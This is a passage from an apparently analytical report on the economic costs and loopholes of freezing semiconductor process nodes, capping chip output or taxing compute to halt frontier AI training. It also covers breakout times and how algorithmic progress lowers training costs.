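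A freeze would delay a more ambitious forecasting goal much longer. Forecasters would like a global model that divides the atmosphere into blocks one kilometre wide, which takes about 2,000 times as much computing power, or 11 doublings. If the price of compute halves every two years, an agency with a fixed budget could afford this in 22 years. With a freeze, it would take 31 to 59 years. It might take even longer because weather models need higher-precision numbers than neural networks do, so they don't benefit from much of the progress in chip design.

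The other two cases are weaker. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five included enough information to work out the computing power used. The strongest of them describes AlphaFold 2, which is itself an AI system. By the study's figures, it used about 10^22 FLOP, around 1% of the limit in the MIRI draft, so a halt on those terms would allow work of this size.

The oil estimate covers only BP, because the records of ExxonMobil and Total were too sparse and Chevron's looked unreliable. It implies that with computing power held constant, BP's success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year as the easy oil runs out. BP's computing power grew fast enough to offset only 10 or 11 of those points, so the success rate would have dropped by more than 60 points over the two decades of its computing records, which is hard to believe. Oil companies clearly value computing, since each of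 the four had a more powerful machine than the weather agency, but the 43-point estimate is probably far too high.

### What cheaper chips add to economic growth

Economists have also tried to measure how much chipmaking and computer manufacturing contribute to a whole country's growth. *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (Parpala, 2014) estimates that chipmaking was 0.4% of the American economy between 1960 and 2007 but produced 30.3% of the growth from innovation, meaning growth that more workers, better education and more equipment can't explain. *New Data on U.S. Productivity Growth by Industry* (Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels, 2010) reports a similar result for computer manufacturing, which made up 0.3% of the economy but 25% of productivity growth.

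The 30.3% figure should be read with caution. Parpala wrote for the American chipmakers' association, though the underlying research is independent. More importantly, industries that use little information technology had negative innovation over the period, which shrinks the total and inflates every positive share. The semiconductor industry directly contributed 2.9% of all economic growth, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year. That 2.9% is still seven times the industry's share of the economy.

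The benefit of chips to their users matters more to the cost of a freeze than the chip industry's own output. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) includes both in its estimate that computers, software and communication equipment added 0.64 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour of work in American business from 2004 to 2012, more than a third of the total. At that rate, information technology would raise output per hour by 6.6% in ten years.

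A freeze would remove only part of this, since programmers would still write new software and companies would still buy more computers. If it removed between a quarter and three-fifths, the same range as for the price of AI compute, output per hour after ten years would be about 1.6% to 3.9% lower than without a freeze. For an economy the size of the United States, each 1% is worth roughly $300 billion a year. This estimate is crude and could be too low if cheaper computing leads to inventions in other industries. Byrne and colleagues considered a future in which faster progress in information technology leads to such inventions and output per hour grows by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.8%, which would make it 7% higher after ten years.

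The estimate could also be too high, because it relies on data from before the AI boom. Some of the gains since then come from AI itself, which a halt would restrict anyway. A newer study, *The impact of Moore's law on productivity slowdown and the labor share*, aims to estimate the effect for all American public companies in a technology survey, but Emery-Xu is still rewriting it.

Even at the low end, these losses would be much larger than the chip companies' losses. But they would be spread over hundreds of millions of people, and hardly anyone could identify the income they had missed.

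### Ten years of electricity

Frozen chips would also use more power than the chips that would have replaced them. Take a group of data centres that uses 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), and suppose that the demand for computation grows by 40% a year. If efficiency improves by a fraction *h* each year, consumption after ten years is

100 × (1.4 / (1 + *h*))^10 terawatt-hours.

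Burns's figure for computers in general, a doubling of efficiency every 2.29 years, makes *h* about 35%. Without the 9.6% a year that Dally attributes to the manufacturing process, *h* is about 23.5%.

| Efficiency of the data centres | Use after ten years |
|---|---|
| Keeps improving at the recent rate | 140 TWh |
| Improves without new manufacturing processes | 350 TWh |
| Never improves | 2,890 TWh |

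By the end of the decade, the freeze would increase electricity use by 210 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $18 billion a year at the average price American data centres pay. The true figure for ordinary servers may be higher, because Dally's breakdown describes AI chips, and designers of ordinary processors have fewer other ways to save power.

The last row is a limit that no freeze would reach. Chip designers would keep improving their designs, and even if they didn't, data centres would become more efficient for some years as their owners replaced old servers with the best permitted ones. If servers last five years, the average one is about two and a half years old, and renewing them all would roughly halve the 2,890. Customers facing 20 times the electricity cost would also run fewer computations, so part of the loss would be services that nobody offered.

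Batteries limit what phones, watches and hearing aids can do, and owners can't get around that limit by buying more electricity. A freeze that blocked TSMC's A16 process would deny these products its 15% to 20% power saving and any savings from later processes.

### Chipmakers, investors and their home countries

Chip companies could keep selling under a node freeze, but their shareholders would lose more than the sales figures suggest, because a share price depends on expected growth. A standard formula puts the value of a company at

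*V* = *D* / (*r* − *g*)

where *D* is the cash it will pay its owners next year, *r* the return that investors require and *g* the rate at which the payments grow. With *r* at 8% and *g* at 5%, the company is worth 33 times next year's payment. If a freeze cut expected growth to 3%, it would be worth 20 times. Investors would lose 40% of their money before the company had lost a single order.

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would each be hurt in a different way. The Dutch company ASML would still sell standard EUV machines, but the High-NA machines it spent years developing would lose much of their purpose. South Korea depends on memory. Samsung and SK Hynix together sold $133 billion worth of chips in 2025, 17% of the world total. Customers can usually replace one company's standard memory chip with another's, which is harder to do with processors. If the freeze also applied to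 memory, CXMT, a Chinese memory maker with state support, could catch up with the Korean companies and then compete on price.

Taiwan keeps more than 90% of its most advanced manufacturing capacity at home, according to Tung, so it would bear most of the damage if other countries slowly caught up with TSMC.

An output cap or a shutdown would cost all three countries much more. TSMC invested $40.9 billion in 2025, a quarter of the industry's spending on fabs and equipment. A cap would stop much of that investment, along with the orders it brings to ASML and hundreds of smaller suppliers.

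Hardly anyone has worked out how to compensate those who would lose from a freeze. The buyouts in Krueger's April proposal go furthest. Buying back the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, excluding any premium for the owners and the far larger sum needed to buy the companies. This estimate may be too high, because many of the chips are several years old and worth less than $30,000.

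A node freeze would need a much smaller compensation fund, because the fabs would stay open. Governments might pay companies for equipment that the rule made useless, and pay researchers who had to change jobs. A 1% levy on chip sales would have raised $8 billion in 2025, which is more than ASML's research budget. Nobody has proposed compensating customers, who would bear most of the cost.

### The memory shortage of 2026

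AI companies also compete with other industries for chips, which the accounting so far leaves out. In 2026 that competition raised memory prices. Manufacturers make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI accelerators from the same kind of silicon wafer as the DRAM in a laptop. When AI companies pay more, manufacturers use more wafers for HBM and have fewer left for laptops and phones. New fabs take years to build, so prices rise in the meantime.

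In January 2026 the research firm TrendForce, which Tung cites, forecast that DRAM sales would grow by 144% that year, to $404 billion, because of severe shortages and higher contract prices. It expected sales of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, to rise by 112%. Combined sales would reach $552 billion, up from about $235 billion in 2025. If manufacturers shipped a fifth more memory than in 2025, the average price would have to roughly double for sales to reach that total. A month earlier, an industry statistics body had forecast memory sales of $295 billion.

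The jump in CXMT's revenue by the third quarter fits the higher forecast, and so do the memory prices that Nvidia's customers were paying.

AI isn't the only cause. Memory has always gone through booms and busts, and sales fell by 29% in 2023. Manufacturers responded by cutting their investment from $66 billion in 2022 to $55 billion, and it was still only $58 billion in 2025. That would have left them with too little capacity for any strong recovery. But Tung identifies AI as the main source of the new demand, and no other buyer was growing nearly as fast.

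A limit on AI chips could make other products cheaper. If governments capped the output of accelerators, memory companies would have to find other customers for the wafers they now use for accelerator memory. The slump of 2023 shows how far their sales can fall when there is too much memory. Buyers of phones, PCs and ordinary servers would benefit at the expense of SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC's other customers might also gain, because phone processors compete with AI accelerators for its most advanced wafers.

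A node freeze on its own would have the opposite effect. AI companies could buy as many chips as before but could no longer get more computing power from each wafer by moving to a denser process. To keep growing, they would need more wafers, and they can outbid almost anyone. So the policy under discussion that restricts AI companies least could be the worst for everyone else, unless governments combined it with a cap on accelerators.

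### Would consumers miss anything?

Demand forecasts give some support to Krueger's claim that consumers would lose little besides AI. The Taiwanese research institute ITRI expects sales of communications chips, a category that phones dominate, to grow by only 4% a year between 2024 and 2029, compared with 17% for computing.

Huawei's phones are partial evidence of how consumers might respond to a freeze, since people in China buy them despite their older, less efficient processors. Some buy them for patriotic reasons, but a phone chip made on a process five years behind the frontier is evidently good enough for many customers. Consumers would at first give up less under a freeze than Huawei's customers do, because they could still buy the best phones already on sale.

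Going back ten years, however, would make phones roughly as capable as they were in 2016, when TSMC's best process was its 16 nm generation. By the wafer prices given earlier, the silicon for a phone processor with 20 billion transistors costs about $26 at 3 nm and $39 at 16 nm. Phone makers could absorb the extra $13, but the 16 nm chip would be about seven and a half times as large and would drain the battery far sooner, so they couldn't use it. They would have to use much simpler chips. Krueger's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the first years of a freeze, but poorly for the dismantling he proposed, unless the fabs that make phone chips stayed open.

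It also covers only what consumers buy for themselves. It leaves out benefits that people rarely credit to the chip industry, such as weather forecasts, parcel routing and new medicines. Productivity estimates include these benefits and suggest a loss of a few percent of income after ten years, which is more than most households spend on electronics.

Governments could try to reduce the loss by exempting some products. Phones are the obvious candidate, since they have the most users and each contributes little to AI training. But letting TSMC develop A14 for phones would turn the node freeze into a limit on AI chips, and governments would then face the problem of defining which chips count as AI chips.

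Exemptions for weather agencies or hospitals would have the same flaw. These users need more computing power, which they can get without a better manufacturing process by buying more of the permitted chips. American weather forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the public, according to an estimate that Thompson and colleagues cite, so a government could justify a considerably larger computer budget to keep improving them. Buying more chips works less well for a hearing aid or a heart monitor, where a second chip would take up space and drain the battery.

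## Does the price of compute hold still if old nodes keep producing?

Other industries would bear these costs even if the freeze failed to keep compute from getting cheaper. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern expects a freeze to come close to doing so, because price cuts from existing fabs would "quickly hit an asymptote" without new research. But chips can get cheaper without a new process. Manufacturers waste fewer chips with practice, fabs pay off their machines, competition reduces profits, and owners keep chips longer when nothing better replaces them. On top of these savings, better chip designs could still raise the computation a dollar buys by 14% to 28% a year, by the earlier estimates. Even if no price fell at first, fabs that kept running would add to the world's supply of chips every year.

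### Practice and paid-off fabs

The cost of making a current accelerator shows how much manufacturers could save. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of a close relative of the B300. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for $2,900 of the $6,400, and advanced packaging for $1,100. The two processor dies, which do the computing, account for less than 15%.

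Those dies come from wafers that Epoch AI prices at $17,000. Its central estimate is that 60% of the dies on a wafer work, so a wafer with room for 60 provides 36 good ones at about $470 each. Epoch AI also estimates that between 65% and 95% of finished packages work, and the dies and memory in a failed package are lost. At 80%, the middle of that range, this waste adds about $950 to the cost of every good chip, about as much as its two dies cost.

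If practice raised die yield to 90% and package yield to 95%, a B200 would cost about $5,300 to make, or 17% less.

Gwern calls the experience curve, in which a product gets cheaper as manufacturers make more of it, one of the more robust observations about manufacturing, and he cites a study that found it in about 60 areas. Each doubling of the total ever made cuts the cost by about the same percentage. This is compatible with his asymptote if output stays constant, because each doubling then takes longer than the last. The AI chips made so far equal about 1.7 years of current output, so at a constant rate the next doubling would take 1.7 years, the one after it 3.3 years and the one after that 6.7. If we assume that each doubling cuts costs by 20%, production costs would fall by 46% in the first ten years and by 18% in the next ten. These estimates may be too high, because TSMC has been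 running its 5 nm family since 2020 and has presumably found the easiest savings already.

A fab also gets cheaper to run once its machines are paid off. TSMC originally planned to spend $12 billion on an Arizona fab that would make 20,000 wafers a month. Spread over five years, that is $10,000 per wafer, more than half of the $17,000 price. After those five years, TSMC could sell the same wafer for $7,000 without earning any less. But this would take only about $550 off the cost of the dies in a B200.

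Published wafer prices are less certain than they look. The $17,000 figure matches a 2020 model by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The model's 5 nm and 7 nm prices are also the same as those in the earlier table of TSMC's nodes. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, noted that all the recent articles he had seen on wafer prices quoted the CSET paper, and that CSET had started from TSMC's financial reports. Jones's company sells cost models to the chip industry, so he was looking at a competitor's work.

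Records of actual sales are better evidence of how prices behave as a process ages. In *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement*, Byrne, Kovak and Michaels (2017) examined individual transactions between foundries and their customers and found that foundries charged substantially different prices even after adjusting for quality. Standard price indexes don't count the saving when a customer switches to a cheaper foundry, so they understate how fast prices fall. A freeze would give customers more opportunities to switch, because Samsung, Intel and perhaps others could eventually match TSMC's best permitted process.

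For AI chips, though, even free wafers would make little difference to the price. The dies in a B200, including those lost in packaging, cost less than 4% of what Nvidia charges for the chip.

### Nvidia's margin

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 at about 80%, implying a price of about $32,000. TechRadar reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a Blackwell chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, and that the investment firm Raymond James estimates the chip costs more than $6,000 to make. Raymond James put the cost of an H100 at $3,320, when buyers were paying $25,000 or more. SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin at over 85%.

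Not all of this is profit, because Nvidia also has to pay for research and software. Epoch AI adds that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips as part of larger systems, probably at lower margins. The $6,400 cost estimate is based on HBM prices of $14 to $17 per gigabyte, which may be too low after the memory shortage of 2026. Nvidia could still cut prices a lot. If competition reduced its margin from 80% to 20%, a $32,000 chip would sell for $8,000.

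Google already gets AI chips without paying Nvidia's margin. It designs its own, called TPUs, and pays its suppliers the cost of production plus a smaller margin. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent this way on a TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an Nvidia GB300 at the end of 2025. This somewhat overstates the TPU's advantage, because it leaves out what Google spends on design.

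A freeze would help competitors take business from Nvidia, since they would no longer have to keep up with a new process every few years. Competition is already growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. But Nvidia could keep improving its designs, and many programmers would still prefer its software. As long as customers want more chips than the industry can make, no supplier has much reason to cut prices.

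### Chips that nobody replaces

Data-centre owners often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity and space. Under a freeze, newer chips could improve only through better design, so owners would have less reason to replace the ones they have. If a chip lasts ten years instead of five, its price covers twice as much computation.

The market already suggests that five years is too short. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100 chips that run into 2029, nine years after that generation appeared. IFP calculates that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, offers about 70% of Blackwell's performance per dollar in training, so an owner loses little by keeping the older chips. The investor Michael Burry, however, has argued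 that technology companies exaggerate their profits by assuming their AI chips will last longer than they will. He may be right about companies that have to compete with new nodes, but a freeze would weaken his argument.

The table shows how each change would affect the cost of the B300 training run of 10^24 FLOP, which was $519,000. The estimates assume that a B300's production costs break down like a B200's and that Nvidia passes savings on to its customers.

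| Change at a fixed node and design | Cost of 10^24 FLOP | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $519,000 | |
| Fabs pay off their machines | $514,000 | 1% |
| Yields reach 90% for dies and 95% for packages | $511,000 | 2% |
| Nvidia's margin falls from 80% to 20% | $334,000 | 36% |
| Chips and servers last ten years instead of five | $322,000 | 38% |
| All four | $222,000 | 57% |

The estimated saving from longer use is probably a little too high, because some chips would break before their tenth year and buyers would pay interest on the purchase price for longer. Compute could still get about 2.3 times cheaper without any new process or design, which is as much as two and a half years of past progress. Gwern is therefore right that such savings run out. But they would take several years to arrive, and the price would fall during that time even though the freeze was supposed to hold it constant.

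### How the supply grows when output doesn't

A freeze on manufacturing processes wouldn't limit how many chips fabs make. Even if governments also held output at its current level, the total stock of chips would still grow for years, because the industry has been expanding so fast that nearly all existing chips are new.

If yearly output has been growing by a factor of *g*, the chips in existence equal

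1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + ... = *g* / (*g* − 1)

years of current output. With *g* at 2.5, that is 1.67 years. If output then stays flat and each chip lasts ten years, the stock settles at ten years of output, which is six times larger. It would be 1.6 times its original size after one year and four times after five, and would reach its final level after nine. If chips last only five years, the stock triples.

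A growth factor of 2.5 is supported by Epoch AI, which reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The faster growth in 2023 hardly matters, because it only makes the oldest chips a smaller part of the total. Growth shows signs of having slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

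Two other estimates give nearly the same result. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If so, two-thirds of the chips that existed at year-end were less than a year old, and the stock equalled 1.5 years of output. Epoch AI's November estimate of a 2.6-fold rise over a year gives 1.6 years.

How much the stock of chips grows depends heavily on which period governments use to define current output. When production grows this fast, the rate at the end of a year is much higher than the yearly average. If governments fixed output at the latest quarter's rate, the existing chips would equal only 1.2 years of output, and the stock would grow about eightfold over a decade.

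Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, counting chips sold up to the end of 2025. If output had stopped growing then, the stock would have levelled off at about 100 million, though limited electricity might have slowed its growth. Those 15 million draw more than 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. At the same efficiency, data centres with 100 million H100-equivalents would need over 130 gigawatts.

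### What this would do to rents

Someone who wants to train a model can rent chips by the hour from a cloud company instead of buying them. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes an H100 cluster about 694,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the run costs $1.9 million, about twice what it would cost an owner who bought H100s at the 2023 price.

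A sixfold increase in supply would normally lower rents, but rents have recently risen while supply was growing even faster. A one-year rental of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to start-ups spending newly raised money. By September, the hourly H100 price on one index had reached $3.28, up 22% in a month. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips were turning to older ones, as 정 reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

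Rental prices for older chips don't always rise. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. That probably reflects a change in the listings more than a rise in any one chip's price, because providers added powerful new Blackwell chips to a group that also contains gaming cards.

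If output stayed flat and the stock grew sixfold over nine or ten years, demand for chips at today's rents would have to grow by about 20% a year to keep rents level. Demand has recently grown much faster than that. But a halt to frontier AI would end the largest training runs, which would leave more chips for everyone else. Whether rents rose or fell would depend mainly on how much people wanted to use existing AI models.

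The cost of energy limits how far rents can fall. An owner who has already paid for a chip does better to rent it out than to leave it idle, as long as the rent covers the running costs. Including its share of servers and cooling, an H100 draws 1.7 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at the average electricity price for American data centres. That is about a twentieth of the October rent. In a severe glut, the cost of renting 10^24 FLOP could therefore drop from $1.9 million to not much more than the $99,000 cost of the energy, without any change in the hardware. Staff and maintenance would keep it somewhat above that.

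Rents could not stay that low forever, because nobody would buy new chips. As old ones broke, supply would shrink until rents covered the cost of replacements again. But if chips last ten years, a glut could last for much of a decade, which is a long time for a halt that relies on expensive compute.

### How far back would a cap have to go?

If stopping at 2 nm is not enough, governments could set the limit at an older process. The table compares the cost of training on chips from four process generations, assuming, as before, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a five-year life.

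| Process | Chip | Cost of 10^24 FLOP | Electricity for 10^24 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2018 design, scaled down | $3.6 million | 6.8 GWh | $356 million | 386,000 |
| 16 nm | 2018 design | $2.0 million | 3.9 GWh | $205 million | 223,000 |
| 7 nm | A100 | $1.3 million | 2.2 GWh | $129 million | 92,000 |
| 4 nm | H100 | $0.9 million | 1.2 GWh | $94 million | 29,000 |
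| 4 nm | B300 | $0.5 million | 0.8 GWh | $52 million | 13,000 |

The A100 figures use a price of $12,000, a power draw of 400 watts and 0.32 times the speed of an H100, all from Epoch AI. The 16 nm row is rougher because it combines the speed of Nvidia's Turing generation, about 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second, with the price of the P100, an earlier chip on the same process. Epoch AI puts that price at $5,700 in 2016, or about $7,500 in today's money. Nvidia's 28 nm chips had no tensor cores, so the 28 nm row shows how the Turing design would perform with 43% fewer transistors in the same area and the same 300 watts of power.

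Training on 28 nm chips, which use a process from 2011, costs only about seven times as much as training on the B300. PauseAI thinks few could afford the $250 million worth of chips behind GPT-4. Governments would have to raise the price of compute almost 500-fold to make 10^24 FLOP cost $250 million.

A cap at 7 nm would not have prevented GPT-4, which was trained on A100s, a 7 nm chip. A developer with 25,000 A100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in 37 days, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. SMIC can already make 7 nm chips, so under this cap China could produce the best permitted chips without acquiring more foreign lithography machines.

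Older processes cost so little extra because silicon is a small part of the total cost. In CSET's 2020 model, for example, a large chip cost $233 on 7 nm and $238 on 5 nm. At the wafer prices given earlier, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cost $139 at 5 nm and $197 at 28 nm, ignoring defects. At 28 nm they would fill about six of the largest dies a lithography machine can print, so most of the extra expense would come from packaging, servers and electricity.

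A rollback also can't undo what designers have learned. Nvidia's K20X, a real 28 nm chip from 2012, performed about 4 trillion operations a second and drew 235 watts. The electricity to perform 10^24 FLOP on K20Xs would cost about $8 million, twice the total cost of the run on the imagined 28 nm chip. Both chips use the same process, but the imagined chip's newer design has tensor cores and uses shorter numbers. Designers could improve it further with the 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic that Nvidia added later.

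The table may understate the disadvantages of old nodes for the largest runs. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 28 nm, a developer would need 386,000 chips working together and 280 megawatts to power them, instead of the 35 that B300s would need. Chips in such a large cluster would probably spend more time waiting for one another. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, the run would cost about $700 million. A rollback would therefore do more to stop very large runs than small ones, and the power supply that very large runs need is hard to conceal.

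Undoing a sevenfold price increase would take 2.8 halvings. If better designs kept halving the price of compute every 2.8 to 5.4 years, the range estimated for a freeze, they would cancel the effect of a rollback to 28 nm in 8 to 15 years.

### An output cap or a tax

An output cap limits supply directly, but it has to be much lower than current output to stop the stock of chips from growing. If chips last ten years, governments would have to cut production to a sixth of its current level. If they last five, cutting it to a third would be enough. Chips that last longer give buyers more computation for their money, but the world also needs fewer new ones to maintain the stock.

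The size of the stock affects safety as well as price. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. If one chip in a thousand went unmonitored, a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would include 15,000 such chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about six months. A stock of 100 million would include 100,000, which could do the same in a month.

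A cap would have to limit total computing power, because designers would otherwise put more of it into each permitted chip or wafer. It would also make chips more expensive. With customers competing for a sixth as many chips, Nvidia would not need to lower its margin and could probably raise it. The extra profit might win the support of companies that would otherwise oppose the policy, but it would also increase the reward for smuggling chips and running unrecorded wafers.

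With a tax, governments would collect that money themselves. A percentage tax would shrink as chips got cheaper, so the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of computing power. A tax of $10,000 per H100-equivalent, for example, would keep the legal price of that much computing power from falling below $10,000, however efficient the factories became. It would raise $230 billion on the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is making in 2026, if customers still bought them all.

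Keeping the full price constant would require a tax that rose every year. Under a freeze, better designs and the remaining gains from existing processes might lower the cost of a $519,000 run to between $43,000 and $130,000 over ten years. Governments would then have to add $389,000 to $476,000 in tax to restore the original price, which is three to eleven times the run's untaxed cost. At those rates, buyers would have a strong reason to look for untaxed chips.

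A tax on new chips wouldn't raise the cost of running old ones. Owners could keep renting out hardware they had bought before the tax, and rents would rise only as the hardware became scarce. Governments could instead tax each hour of use, but they would have to monitor the data centres.

The greater weakness is that a tax applies to customers but not to governments. A state that makes its own chips pays only the cost of production, which for a B200 is about $2,800 per H100-equivalent. If it taxes a state-owned laboratory, it only moves money between its own accounts. A price floor could keep companies and criminals out of AI training, but it would barely affect the countries most capable of building a forbidden system. A cap applies to states too, if inspectors can enforce it.

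### Breakout time

A country could also break the agreement openly. Its breakout time is how long it would then need to complete a forbidden training run. Other countries would have that long to respond.

A government that seized a million existing H100-equivalents could break out quickly, performing 10^27 FLOP in about a month. If a node freeze allowed its stock to grow sixfold, it could finish in five days. An output cap that kept the stock constant would leave breakout time at a month. A rollback to 7 nm would lengthen it to three months for a government with a million A100s, but only after the newer chips had worn out or governments had collected them. The price of compute has little effect on these times, because a country that already owns the chips doesn't have to buy any.

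If governments destroyed the chips but left the fabs standing, a country with its own fabs could make new chips. The first wafers would be ready after about three months. After that, a fab the size TSMC originally planned for Arizona could produce enough dies for 800,000 H100-equivalents a month. With enough memory and packaging, the country could have a million working accelerators within about half a year.

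Dismantling the supply chain would add far more time, perhaps the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest. They still prefer to keep the chips, partly because they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would prevent a breakout. To prevent one, other governments would have to detect a breach, agree on a response and carry it out within weeks.

The ten-year breakout time also depends on how much of the industry governments dismantle. A country that kept its phone-chip fabs could switch them to AI dies. It would still need HBM and advanced packaging, so closing the plants that supply them would slow it down. But rebuilding those plants would be much easier than recreating EUV lithography, so breakout would probably take a few years rather than ten.

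## If compute stops getting cheaper, does training dangerous AI stop getting cheaper?

A run of 10^24 FLOP produces a better model in 2026 than it did in 2023, because developers have learned to get more out of the same computation. The cost of training an AI with a given capability is the product of two things:

cost of a capability = FLOP needed × price per FLOP

A freeze affects only the price of compute, not the number of FLOP needed to train a dangerous AI. That number falls as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, improvements known as algorithmic progress. Even if the price never fell again, dangerous training would keep getting cheaper as long as that progress continued.

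### How fast does the computation needed fall?

In the main stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score the predictions. For each token they take the probability *p* that the model gave to the one that actually came next, and then they average the negative logarithms:

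loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a better model would have a lower one.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress uses this measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an almost threefold drop each year. Matthew Barnett, in his argument against a long pause, used an older estimate for computer vision of a halving every nine months.

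Later work suggests that small developers gained much less than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the total gain, about 22,000-fold over the period. They removed the improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but together the improvements saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped. Even after allowing for what they couldn't test, they estimated the total gain for small models at less than 100-fold.

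Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves proportionally more computation in larger runs. It replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. In tests on small models, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the largest runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another 3.7. This is a long extrapolation, since their biggest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and leading models have thousands of times more.

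If they are right, someone with a few dozen smuggled chips benefits less from algorithmic progress than a company with 100,000. They measured a 7.9-fold gain, and a technique that uses only part of the network for each token doubles that to about 16-fold over 11 years, or about 1.3-fold a year. Their upper limit of 100-fold would be 1.5-fold a year.

For frontier models, newer estimates are higher than threefold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and put models and tests on one scale with the formula

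score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark, α how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the computation needed to train a frontier model to a given capability fell about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. The range is wide, but a higher figure makes sense, because benchmarks also register what a model learns after pretraining. Part of the saving is only a postponed cost, however. Many recent models do well on tests by reasoning at length, so they use more computation every time they answer.

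### Cheaper answers and falling loss

Two results from late 2026 look even more dramatic, but neither measures the cost of training. In September, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

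The price customers pay to use an already trained model falls when chips get cheaper, when AI companies accept lower margins, and when developers train small models to imitate large ones, which they can do only after someone has paid to train the large one. How fast it falls varies greatly with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell by anywhere from 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

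The low cost of running AI models still matters to anyone enforcing a halt, because it gives many more people access to existing capabilities. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If someone released a dangerous model before a freeze began, the freeze would not make that model expensive to run.

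The other result comes from loss figures that OpenAI's chief scientist released in November for the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

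OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computation each model used, as Raschka points out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) gives a plausible explanation that combines both. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had been idle. If so, the curve is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and that pace may not last.

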